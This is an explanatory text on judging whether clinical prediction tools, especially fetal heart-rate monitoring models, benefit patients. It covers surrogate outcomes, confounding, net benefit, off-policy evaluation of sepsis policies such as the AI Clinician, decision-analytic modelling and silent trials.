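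Fogelberg and colleagues counted a pH below 7.10 as acidaemia after a caesarean in the first stage of labour, before the cervix is fully open, and a pH below 7.05 after other births. They reasoned that a baby at 7.08 would probably have got worse without the caesarean. About a tenth of their 364 affected babies had no reading below 7.05. The looser cut-off includes babies whose pH was partway through its decline when the caesarean interrupted it, but misses those delivered before their pH had fallen much.

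Other researchers put treatment into the model. *Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)*, a study of a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, used two drug treatments as predictors and counted delivery before 34 weeks as one of the bad outcomes. Both choices have drawbacks. If treatment is part of the outcome, the model gives high scores to patients whom doctors had already decided to treat, whether or not they were in danger. If treatment is a predictor, it often raises the predicted risk because doctors treat the sickest patients, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The model may then count a protective drug as a sign of danger.

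A more direct approach is to estimate what would happen to each patient under a stated treatment plan, such as no operation. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this prediction under intervention and lists several statistical methods for it, including weighting. In the example above, 50 of the 1,000 women with the severe pattern stayed in labour, and 15 of their babies had acidaemia. If each of the 50 gets a weight of 20, they represent all 1,000, and the estimated risk is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. For the mild pattern, the 900 women who stayed in labour each get a weight of 1.11, which gives an estimated risk of 6%, so the model now ranks the two patterns correctly.

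The method assumes that among women with the same recorded data, the decision to operate was unrelated to the baby's risk. That is hard to believe of a labour ward. Doctors who waited despite a severe pattern probably had a reason, perhaps that the woman was minutes from giving birth. In that case, the babies of the other 950 women would have faced a risk above 30% if doctors had waited. The method also needs some women for whom staff waited. If every woman with the severe pattern had a caesarean, the records would contain no information about the risk of waiting. "No operation" also needs a time limit, since no ward leaves a failing labour alone indefinitely. A midwife can use an estimate of the risk if nobody operates in the next hour.

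### Alerts that repeat what staff know or come too late

Sensitivity counts every affected baby a tool flags, including those staff had already noticed. Suppose two tools are tested on the same 100 babies with acidaemia. The first flags 80, but midwives had already called a doctor for 75 of them. The second flags 60, of whom 30 had gone unnoticed. The second tool has lower sensitivity but offers 30 chances to help, compared with 5 for the first.

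A sign can also be strongly associated with harm and still add little as a warning. In Fogelberg and colleagues' data, a heart rate with almost no variation for at least five minutes occurred in 13.7% of babies with acidaemia and 0.5% of healthy ones, an odds ratio of 30. Yet removing this sign from their criteria did not significantly change sensitivity. They think the sign appears late, after other abnormalities that the criteria already include.

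Evaluators can partly repair both faults by finding out when staff first responded, then counting only alerts that came before the response and early enough to be useful. If a unit needs 30 minutes to get from a decision to a birth, an alert ten minutes before the birth shouldn't count. This requires accurate times, but midwives often write up an emergency afterwards. It also assumes that acting earlier would have changed the outcome, which stored traces can't confirm.

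Discarding the last hour of every trace is a cruder way to test for early warning, and it is flawed because doctors choose when a caesarean happens. Staff may already be worried an hour before an emergency caesarean, whereas an hour before an ordinary birth is just a late stage of labour. Fogelberg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing babies born by first-stage caesarean with healthy babies at the same cervical dilation. Making predictions at fixed times after monitoring begins, such as every hour, avoids using the time of birth, but accuracy will probably be lower. Fogelberg and colleagues expect that including earlier recordings might have reduced specificity for every set of criteria they compared.

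### How well cord blood pH stands in for injury

CTG models mostly predict cord blood pH. Correia, Mascarenhas and Mascarenhas (2025), in *Smart Pregnancy*, describe two large models, both of which predict pH. Staff can measure pH within minutes of birth, and a low value is common enough to study. But parents and doctors want to prevent brain injury, which most babies with a low pH don't have.

Three studies have measured how often harm follows. The Danish study *Umbilical Cord pH Levels and Neonatal Morbidity and Mortality* covered 340,431 full-term babies. *Neonatal encephalopathy and hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy* reports that study's figures for severe outcomes, which include death, seizures, cooling treatment, mechanical ventilation and low blood sugar. In *Incidence of encephalopathy and comorbidity in infants with perinatal asphyxia*, Vega-del-Val, Arnaez and colleagues (2024) repeatedly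 checked babies at a Spanish hospital for encephalopathy (disturbed brain function) during their first six hours. In *Cerebral Palsy Risk by Combined Apgar Score and Umbilical Cord Blood pH*, Pedersen, Lindhard and colleagues (2026) followed 825,159 Danish children who survived their first year. They combined pH with the Apgar score five minutes after birth, which runs from 0 to 10 and is normal at 7 or more.

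| Babies | Outcome | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| pH 7.10–7.19 (Denmark) | Severe newborn outcome | 0.4% |
| pH 7.00–7.09 (Denmark) | Severe newborn outcome | 0.8% |
| pH below 7.00 (Denmark) | Severe newborn outcome | 9.8% |
| pH 7.01–7.10 (Spain) | Moderate or severe encephalopathy | 0 of 176 |
| pH 7.00 or lower (Spain) | Moderate or severe encephalopathy | 9 of 117 |
| pH below 7.00, Apgar 7–10 (Denmark) | Cerebral palsy | 14 of 2,463 (0.6%) |
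| pH below 7.00, Apgar 0–3 (Denmark) | Cerebral palsy | 22 of 145 (15.2%) |

The risk of a severe outcome rises steeply around a pH of 7.00, but many studies set their cut-off at 7.05 or 7.10. If we assume, generously, that low pH itself causes the harm, moving 1,000 babies from below 7.00 into the 7.00–7.09 band would prevent about 90 severe outcomes, but an evaluator who counts babies below 7.10 would record no improvement. Moving 1,000 babies from 7.00–7.09 into the next band up would prevent about five, but the evaluator would record 1,000 successes.

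The cerebral palsy figures vary just as widely. About 1 in 1,000 of all the Danish children had the condition. Given that baseline, a tool would have to prevent about 210 cases of pH below 7.00 with a normal Apgar score to avert one case of cerebral palsy, but only about seven cases with an Apgar score of 0 to 3.

Most children with cerebral palsy had normal cord blood. Among the 631 children with cerebral palsy whom Pedersen and colleagues could classify by both measures, 404 (64%) had a pH of 7.20 or higher. A tool that prevented all acidaemia could do little for these 404 children.

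There is some evidence that moderately low pH values matter more than the table suggests. *Correlation of low birth pH with cognitive and language outcomes* followed apparently healthy babies with a pH between 7.0 and 7.15. At age two, 32% had nonverbal cognitive scores below 85, about twice the share expected on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. But the study included no children with a normal pH, so it can't show how many such children from the same area would have scored as low on the same parent-completed questionnaire.

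Cord pH also depends on how a baby is born. According to *Short-Term Clinical and Biochemical Outcomes of Infants Born After 34 Weeks*, babies born by planned caesarean without labour have a pH similar to an adult's, and ordinary vaginal births produce lower values. A tool that led doctors to operate early on everyone could therefore raise the average pH without preventing any injuries. In *Intrapartum cardiotocographic patterns and perinatal outcomes in extremely preterm births*, de Klerk, de Vries and colleagues (2026) warn that cord pH results are more often missing for very premature babies in poor condition, because staff are busy resuscitating them. They used the Apgar score as their main outcome instead.

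An evaluator could use a harder outcome, such as death, encephalopathy or cerebral palsy, but these are rare, and the evaluator has to assume that something in labour caused them. The treatment paradox also affects them, because cooling after birth protects some injured babies. Children with both a pH below 7.20 and a low Apgar score had 67 times the reference group's risk of cerebral palsy before Danish hospitals adopted cooling and 35 times afterwards. Cooling may not explain the whole fall, but a tool judged by cerebral palsy could score lower today for detecting the same danger. A reasonable compromise is to count babies who have both a pH below 7.00 and an Apgar score below 7. In the Danish data, about 8 in 10,000 babies with both measurements meet this definition.

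### How an accurate model can do harm

A model can predict correctly and still lead doctors to treat the wrong patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model from the records of past patients, all of whom got radiotherapy, and finds that those with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital therefore stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped most.

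With invented numbers for 200 patients, the result looks like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, yet the model's AUC has risen, because withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse outlook has widened the gap in outcomes between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

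Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model came into use, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, the model does harm if doctors withdraw a treatment from a group it helped, or start giving one to a group it hurts. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall. This holds whatever the AUC was on past records, so a better external validation does not rule out harm. In their simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1.

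Calibration is a better warning sign. In the example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to patients. Good calibration throughout therefore suggests that the tool is useless. In a more complicated setting, though, benefits to some patients and harm to others with the same predicted risk could cancel out and leave the calibration intact.

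Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that restricts ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold the machine and the patient dies. After several years, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and its estimate for such patients drops to 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, nobody finds out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that this knowledge is lost even when the patient would have died anyway, because doctors never see what treatment could have done.

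*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Learning from these patients assumes that they resemble the ones doctors gave up on, but doctors may well have treated them because they looked stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that estimate how much a treatment would help each patient. Such models need either large, detailed trials or records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

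### When a successful tool seems to lose accuracy

On a labour ward, doctors intervene for the babies at highest risk. If the intervention works, the gap in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk babies narrows, and the tool's measured accuracy falls. In the earlier example of 10,000 births, 100 babies are heading for acidaemia and the tool flags 80 of them. Suppose staff see the alerts and prevent acidaemia in 40 of the flagged babies. Of the 60 cases that remain, 40 were flagged, so measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 67%. If staff prevented all 80, the only babies with acidaemia would be the 20 the tool missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero.

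In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, a tool whose true accuracy never changed appeared to lose about 40% of its sensitivity and 65% of its positive predictive value when the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points. They propose a correction:

sensitivity = 1 − (cases without an alert) / (cases there would have been without the tool)

In the example this is 1 − 20/100, or 80%, which is right. But an evaluator who knows that there would have been 100 cases without the tool, and can count 60 with it, already knows that the tool prevented 40. The correction therefore needs the tool's effect on outcomes as an input and can't serve as evidence of it. Ansari and colleagues estimate that effect from how often staff intervene and how well the intervention works. This estimate again assumes no unmeasured confounding. It also assumes that the tool makes one prediction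 per patient, which isn't true of a CTG tool that updates continuously, and that the tool influences care only through its alerts, which isn't true if midwives learn from it.

A developer could use this argument to excuse a bad model. The Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases at Michigan, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a beneficial effect might explain poor results like these. The formula offers a check. If the true sensitivity had been 60%, the 1,709 missed cases would have been 40% of about 4,270. The alerts would then have had to prevent about 1,700 cases, or two in every three that the model correctly predicted. That is very hard to believe, so poor prediction must account for most of the result.

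Guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency nevertheless centres on monitoring predictive performance, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues. Fosset and colleagues recommend tracking patients' outcomes separately, because a tool can still help after its accuracy falls, or stop helping while it remains accurate. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, a ward should first check how many affected babies the tool didn't flag. If the alerts are preventing harm, that number stays at 20 per 10,000 births while the total number of affected babies falls from 100 to 60. If the model has only deteriorated, the total stays at 100 and the number of missed babies rises to 33. The comparison is fair only if the women and the rest of their care haven't changed.

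## Estimating likely benefit from past records

An evaluator can use past records to work out how much a tool would help if certain assumptions were true. The assumptions are needed because the records can't show what staff would have done with the tool. *When impact trials are not feasible* (Janse, Stel and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways of doing this. Most of them need a tool with a fixed rule, such as calling a senior doctor whenever the predicted risk reaches 5%. If the tool only displays a number, the evaluator has to guess what each midwife would do with it.

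### Counting changed decisions

A tool can help only if it changes what staff do. To find out how often care would change, the evaluator runs the tool on past patients' records and counts the patients for whom its recommendation differs from what staff did.

Janse and colleagues describe a British study of 39,476 people with chronic kidney disease. It compared two ways for family doctors to decide which patients to refer to a kidney specialist. One was to follow a national guideline. The other was to refer anyone whose risk of kidney failure within five years was above 3% according to a prediction model, the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. Switching from the guideline to the model-based rule would add 3,483 referrals and remove 2,386. Total referrals would rise by only 1,097, but the decision would change for 5,869 people, or 15%.

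The count doesn't show whether those 5,869 people would be better off. Major and colleagues (2019), in *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease*, also counted the patients who later developed kidney failure but would not have qualified for referral under each rule. According to the review *Primary and specialist care interaction and referral patterns*, the equation alone either missed as many of these patients as the guideline did or required far more referrals. A rule that combined the equation with a urine protein test found more of them with fewer referrals. In Sweden, *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* found that the equation did better than current criteria, mainly by avoiding unnecessary referrals.

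Comparing two rules is informative only if doctors follow the existing one, and they often don't. The same review cites a study of 362,084 patients who had never seen a kidney specialist. Of the 66,276 who met a criterion for referral, doctors referred 18%. They also referred 10,015 patients who met no criterion. A new rule may therefore differ greatly from current practice even if it is close to the guideline.

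A labour ward should compare a tool's alerts with the decisions its midwives actually made. Suppose the tool would have raised an alert in 1,565 of 10,000 labours, and in 1,200 of these a midwife had already called a doctor. The alerts could then have changed care in at most 365 labours. If 15 of those 365 babies had acidaemia, the alerts could have prevented no more than 15 cases. The true number would be lower, because staff would ignore some alerts and sometimes have good reason not to act, such as when birth is minutes away.

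### Net benefit

A tool that finds more affected babies usually raises more false alarms too. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts among n patients, and t is the lowest risk at which staff would want to act. Choosing t is a value judgement. Staff who would intervene at a risk of 5% accept 19 unnecessary interventions for every necessary one, so the formula counts each false alert as one nineteenth of a true one.

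The maternity unit that tested a model on 500 stored labours measured a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. In 10,000 ordinary births, 100 of them with acidaemia, that means 80 true alerts and 1,485 false ones. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is

0.0080 − 0.1485 × 0.0526 ≈ +0.0002

which is worth as much as finding two affected babies in 10,000 births with no false alerts at all. But the confidence interval for the sensitivity went down to 65%. At that value the net benefit is about −0.0013, and the unit would do better to leave the model switched off. With only 40 affected babies in the dataset, the unit can't tell whether the model does more good than harm.

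The evaluator has to scale the results to ordinary births before using the formula. Applying the formula directly to the 500 stored labours, 8% of which ended in acidaemia, gives +0.057, which is about 300 times too high.

The answer also depends on how staff weigh a false alert against missing a baby who needed one. The next table uses the same alerts and changes only that weight.

| False alerts staff would accept to find one case | t | Net benefit at 80% sensitivity | Net benefit at 65% sensitivity |
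|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | +0.0050 | +0.0035 |
| 19 | 5% | +0.0002 | −0.0013 |
| 9 | 10% | −0.0085 | −0.0100 |

If an alert leads only to a closer look at the trace, staff may accept 49 false alerts for each true one, and the model is worth using. If it leads to a caesarean, even nine may be too many. In both cases, net benefit keeps the same sign across the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity, so this small dataset is enough to tell whether the model is worth using. The dataset is insufficient only when the staff's threshold is close to the model's positive predictive value, here 5.1%, because net benefit is zero when the two are equal.

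A decision curve is a graph of net benefit over a range of values of t, with the model's alert threshold changing to match t. It normally includes two alternatives for comparison, treating everyone and treating no one. Janse and colleagues describe a study of a model for deciding when kidney patients should have surgery to prepare a blood vessel for dialysis. At almost every value of t, the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, treating no one, or using the usual cut-off for kidney function.

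On a labour ward, the model should be compared with the midwives' own judgement. Suppose that midwives without the model called a doctor for 60 of the 100 affected babies and for 800 others. At a threshold of 5%, their net benefit would be +0.0018, well above the model's. Even this figure would understate the midwives' benefit, because any call that prevented acidaemia would count as a false alarm.

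Janse and colleagues point out that decision curves assume that every patient above the threshold gets the treatment and that the treatment is fully effective. Suppose staff would accept 19 unnecessary operations to prevent one case, but an operation prevents acidaemia in only 30% of the babies who would otherwise develop it. The 80 true alerts then prevent 24 cases, and the net benefit falls from +0.0002 to −0.0054. Staff can allow for this by choosing a higher t, but only if they know how well the treatment works.

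### Comparing patients by whether their treatment matched the advice

Outcome modelling tries to measure the effect of treatment in the records themselves. The evaluator works out what the tool would have recommended for each past patient and sorts the patients into four groups. For a tool that recommends urgent caesareans, these are:

| | No caesarean | Caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would not have recommended one | Matched | Not matched |
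| Tool would have recommended one | Not matched | Matched |

The evaluator should compare matched and unmatched women within the same row, because the full matched and unmatched groups would contain different proportions of high-risk and low-risk women. The comparison in the bottom row estimates the effect of a caesarean on women for whom the tool recommends one, and the top row gives the same estimate for the other women. If staff had followed the tool, only the unmatched women would have been treated differently, so Janse and colleagues advise checking whether the results from the matched women also apply to the unmatched women.

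Confounding can reverse the result. Suppose the tool recommends a caesarean in 1,000 labours, and a caesarean halves the risk of acidaemia for every baby. In 200 of these labours the doctor can see something worrying that isn't in the records.

| | Acidaemia after caesarean | Acidaemia without caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried | 15 of 150 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Doctor not worried | 3 of 150 (2%) | 26 of 650 (4%) |
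| Total | 18 of 300 (6.0%) | 36 of 700 (5.1%) |

An evaluator who sees only the totals would conclude that caesareans cause acidaemia and that staff should ignore the tool.

In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used intensive care records to study patients with dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis. All were getting norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). Of those who also got a second vasopressor, vasopressin, 53.8% died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those who got norepinephrine alone. But doctors had given vasopressin to sicker patients, whose typical norepinephrine dose was already more than twice as high. After adjustment, the difference in deaths within 14 days was 1.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 7.8 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

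The method also needs overlap, or positivity, which means that some patients got the treatment and other, similar patients did not. Overlap is often poor with prediction models because doctors tend to base their decisions on the same measurements as the model. Zhang, Han and colleagues had to drop 620 of 3,035 patients because these patients were almost certain to get, or almost certain not to get, at least one of the treatments the study compared. The results therefore don't apply to patients like these.

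They then repeated the analysis in a second database. In the first, adding another drug, epinephrine, had appeared to reduce the death rate by 9.7 percentage points. In the second, it appeared to increase the rate by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from a 26-point decrease to a 28-point increase. Even databases with tens of thousands of intensive care stays can contain only a few hundred comparable patients.

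### Weighting past patients when the tool advises repeatedly

When a tool gives advice many times during a patient's care, off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened if staff had always followed it. A policy here is a rule for choosing treatment from a patient's current condition. The evaluator finds past patients whose treatment matched the tool's policy and gives them extra weight so that they also represent similar patients who were treated differently.

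Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the basic calculation. Each patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁)/b(a₁)] × [π(a₂)/b(a₂)] × …

with one fraction for each decision. Here a₁ is the treatment the patient got at the first decision, b(a₁) is the probability that doctors would give it to a patient in that condition, and π(a₁) is the probability that the tool would recommend it. The evaluator multiplies each patient's outcome by the weight and averages the results.

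If the tool recommends only one treatment at each decision, π is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch removes the patient from the calculation. With a 50% chance of a match at each of ten decisions, about 10 in 10,000 patients remain (0.5¹⁰), each with a weight of 1,024.

| Chance of a match at each decision | Records left of 10,000 after 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
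|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 282 | 8 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |

Ten records are too few to study acidaemia. If 1% of babies have it, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten does, and a single case would put the estimated rate at 10%. The method works better when the tool nearly always agrees with doctors, but such a tool can do little to improve their decisions.

The patients who remain are also unusual. On a labour ward, the staff's decisions would match the tool's recommendations throughout most uneventful labours, since both would be to carry on, but would differ at least once in many of the long, difficult ones. The evaluator would therefore lose most of the labours in which the tool might have mattered, and would have to give very large weights to the few remaining.

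Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on sepsis records, with a policy that set the doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of the 3,855 test patients as the policy advised throughout. Those patients had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched the treatment of only 167 patients. With one common version of the method, the policy that appeared to save the most lives was never giving fluids or vasopressors. It matched only the patients who had needed neither treatment, and they were the least ill.

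When doctors stop a vasopressor, the patient may be recovering, or the family may have agreed to let the patient die in comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that the data often lack a label distinguishing the two. Zhang, Han and colleagues excluded patients who had moved to comfort care before their septic shock began, but this doesn't address later decisions.

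### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of off-policy evaluation in medicine is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which sequence of actions leads to the best final result. They developed the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others. The system sorted patients into 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours.

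Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the system's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival). Patients at the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the system. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the system recommended.

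Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the original paper's results. They argued that the method ignores hard cases. If doctors treated a very sick patient who then died, the death lowers the doctors' score but not the score of a policy that would have done something different. They also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

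In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both drugs. This answers the single-patient example well. They also explained that the no-drug policy's score reflected only the healthiest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have the same bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This argument is less convincing, because the bias depends on which patients happened to match the policy, and a policy that prescribes more drugs can also match an unusual group.

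The developers also pointed out that in two thirds of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This makes the advice less unusual, but 5% is a very low rate for off-policy evaluation. If doctors matched the advice 5% of the time at each of three decisions, about one patient in 8,000 would be treated as advised at all three.

The finding that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the recommended dose is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own sepsis policy and got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to be right.

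Three of the AI Clinician's developers had helped write that critique, and the team never presented the system as ready for patients. They called for clinical trials in the 2018 paper and described off-policy evaluation as a very difficult problem in their reply. They later tested the system on patient data shown to off-duty clinicians, and then planned a bedside study in four British intensive care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry page.

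### Later sepsis studies

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to narrower decisions. The OVISS study, published in 2025, used it to decide only when to start vasopressin. The system's policy typically started the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The projected odds ratio for death was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

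Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, think this benefit is larger than one would expect. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the risk ratio for death at 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), though those trials didn't test the timing that OVISS recommends. OVISS also lacked data on some important influences on survival, including antibiotics and whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection. Its E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it made both vasopressin treatment and the outcome about 46% more likely. Severity of illness could easily have an effect that large if the recorded measurements captured it poorly.

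The choice of statistical method can also determine the conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used two methods on the same sepsis records to compare always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, on a scale where lower is better. The first method gave scores of 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, practically a tie. The second gave 62.1 and 68.6, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An evaluator who ran only the second would report a clear advantage for fluids.

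Average results can hide harm to some patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 past patients. They judged the advice better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need help.

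Developers of newer systems still have too few matching patients. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a system in which a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes doses and a second model picks among them. Staying close to what doctors do should make more records usable. They estimate that the system would do better than doctors, but warn that weights multiplied over a whole stay can become concentrated on a few patients, which makes an estimate imprecise when a system's choices often differ from doctors'. They rely less on weights by also modelling outcomes, but the estimate then depends on whether that model is right about treatments doctors rarely gave.

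A report of an off-policy evaluation should describe the patients who account for most of the total weight and give the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. It should also give the scores of obviously bad policies, such as never treating anyone, because the tool's score should not be trusted if one of these policies scores higher than the doctors.

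### Decision-analytic models

A decision-analytic model combines figures from different sources. The evaluator lists the steps from prediction to outcome, gives each a probability, and calculates the expected outcome. The estimate of the tool's accuracy may come from past records, the effect of treatment from trials, and the response of staff from a survey or a guess.

*Decision analytic modeling was useful to assess the impact* (2019) applies the method to the HEART score, which predicts serious heart problems in patients with chest pain. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the score's recommendations and how often their departures were based on relevant knowledge about the patient, which the study calls informed deviation. When doctors followed the recommendations half the time and their departures were never informed, they missed more heart problems than under usual care,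 and costs rose. When at least half of the departures were informed, using the score reduced both missed problems and costs, however often doctors followed it.

The labour-ward example in the first section was a small model of this kind. It assumed that the tool flagged 80% of acidaemia cases, that staff would otherwise have overlooked half of those, that they acted on 60% of alerts, and that acting prevented acidaemia in 30% of those cases. On these assumptions, the tool prevented about 7 cases in 10,000 births. If it has the specificity measured on the 500 stored labours, it would also produce 1,485 false alerts, and staff would act on 60% of them, or 891. If one in ten of those 891 led to a caesarean, the ward would perform 89 unnecessary operations, about 12 for each case of acidaemia prevented.

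All these inputs are uncertain, so the evaluator should vary them. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range tried | Cases prevented per 10,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65% to 90% | 5.9 to 8.1 |
| Alerts staff act on | 40% to 80% | 4.8 to 9.6 |
| Flagged cases staff would have overlooked | 25% to 75% | 3.6 to 10.8 |
| Cases that acting prevents | 10% to 50% | 2.4 to 12.0 |

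The estimated number of cases the tool prevents ranges from fewer than one, with every input at its lowest value, to 27, with every input at its highest. Sensitivity affects the estimate least, yet it is the only one of the four inputs that a standard validation study measures. A unit that spent another year collecting traces to measure sensitivity more precisely would hardly narrow the range. The unit would learn more by finding out how often its midwives overlook a case that the tool flags.

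If the estimated benefit is trivial even with the most favourable plausible inputs, the hospital can drop the tool. A large estimated benefit is a reason to test the tool further, but the estimate can still be wrong. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a Dutch trial of a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients. The anaesthetists who saw the predictions gave significantly more anti-nausea drugs, and earlier trials had shown that the drugs work. A decision-analytic model would therefore have forecast less nausea, but nausea didn't become less common. The predictions may have been too inaccurate, the extra doses too few or the drugs weaker than expected, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the results.

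## Silent trials and tests with clinicians on stored cases

Some of the most uncertain inputs to the decision-analytic model of the labour ward were how often staff would have overlooked a case that the tool flags and how often they would act on an alert. A hospital can start measuring these before the tool affects any patient, by running it on live patients with the output hidden or by showing the output to clinicians who are judging stored cases.

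### How a silent trial works

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define a silent trial as integrating an AI system into the hospital systems where it will work, without affecting patient care. On a labour ward, it would have four steps:

1. The developers freeze the model and its alert threshold.
2. The hospital connects the tool to the CTG monitors and the maternity records.
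3. The software stores every prediction, with the time and the data behind it, and shows nothing to the staff.
4. After the births, researchers compare the stored alerts with what staff did and how the babies were.

The live connection matters because a finished record is tidier than the data available during labour. The record may list a blood result under its sampling time, even though the result reached the system two hours later. Researchers can later rerun the model on the finished record of the same labour. If the new prediction differs from the live one, the tool was working with late, missing or since-corrected data.

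In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues report that their model failed badly at this stage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original data. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on current patients at a Toronto children's hospital without telling the clinical team the results, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It classified nearly all of the 523 kidneys as obstructed, though only 136 were.

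The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys was different, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. They had intended the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but in the second trial it caught 97% and cleared only 54% of the others. A hospital may therefore have to reset the threshold even for a model that ranks patients well.

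A silent trial can also expose a badly chosen set of test patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical records, gives the example of researchers excluding patients because of something that became known only after the prediction. Breda and colleagues' CTG model, trained only on vaginal births, has this problem. Staff on the ward don't yet know which women will have a caesarean, so the tool has to make predictions for all of them.

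### What to measure, and for how long

How long a silent trial should run depends on the question it is meant to answer. The next table assumes a ward with 3,000 monitored births a year and the model from the earlier example, which flags 80% of babies with acidaemia and 15% of the rest.

| Question | Labours needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a data fault that affects 1 labour in 100? (95% chance of seeing it at least once) | 300 | 5 weeks |
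| What share of labours set off an alert, to within 2 percentage points? | 1,270 | 5 months |
| What share of affected babies does the tool flag, to within 5 percentage points? | 24,600 | 8 years |

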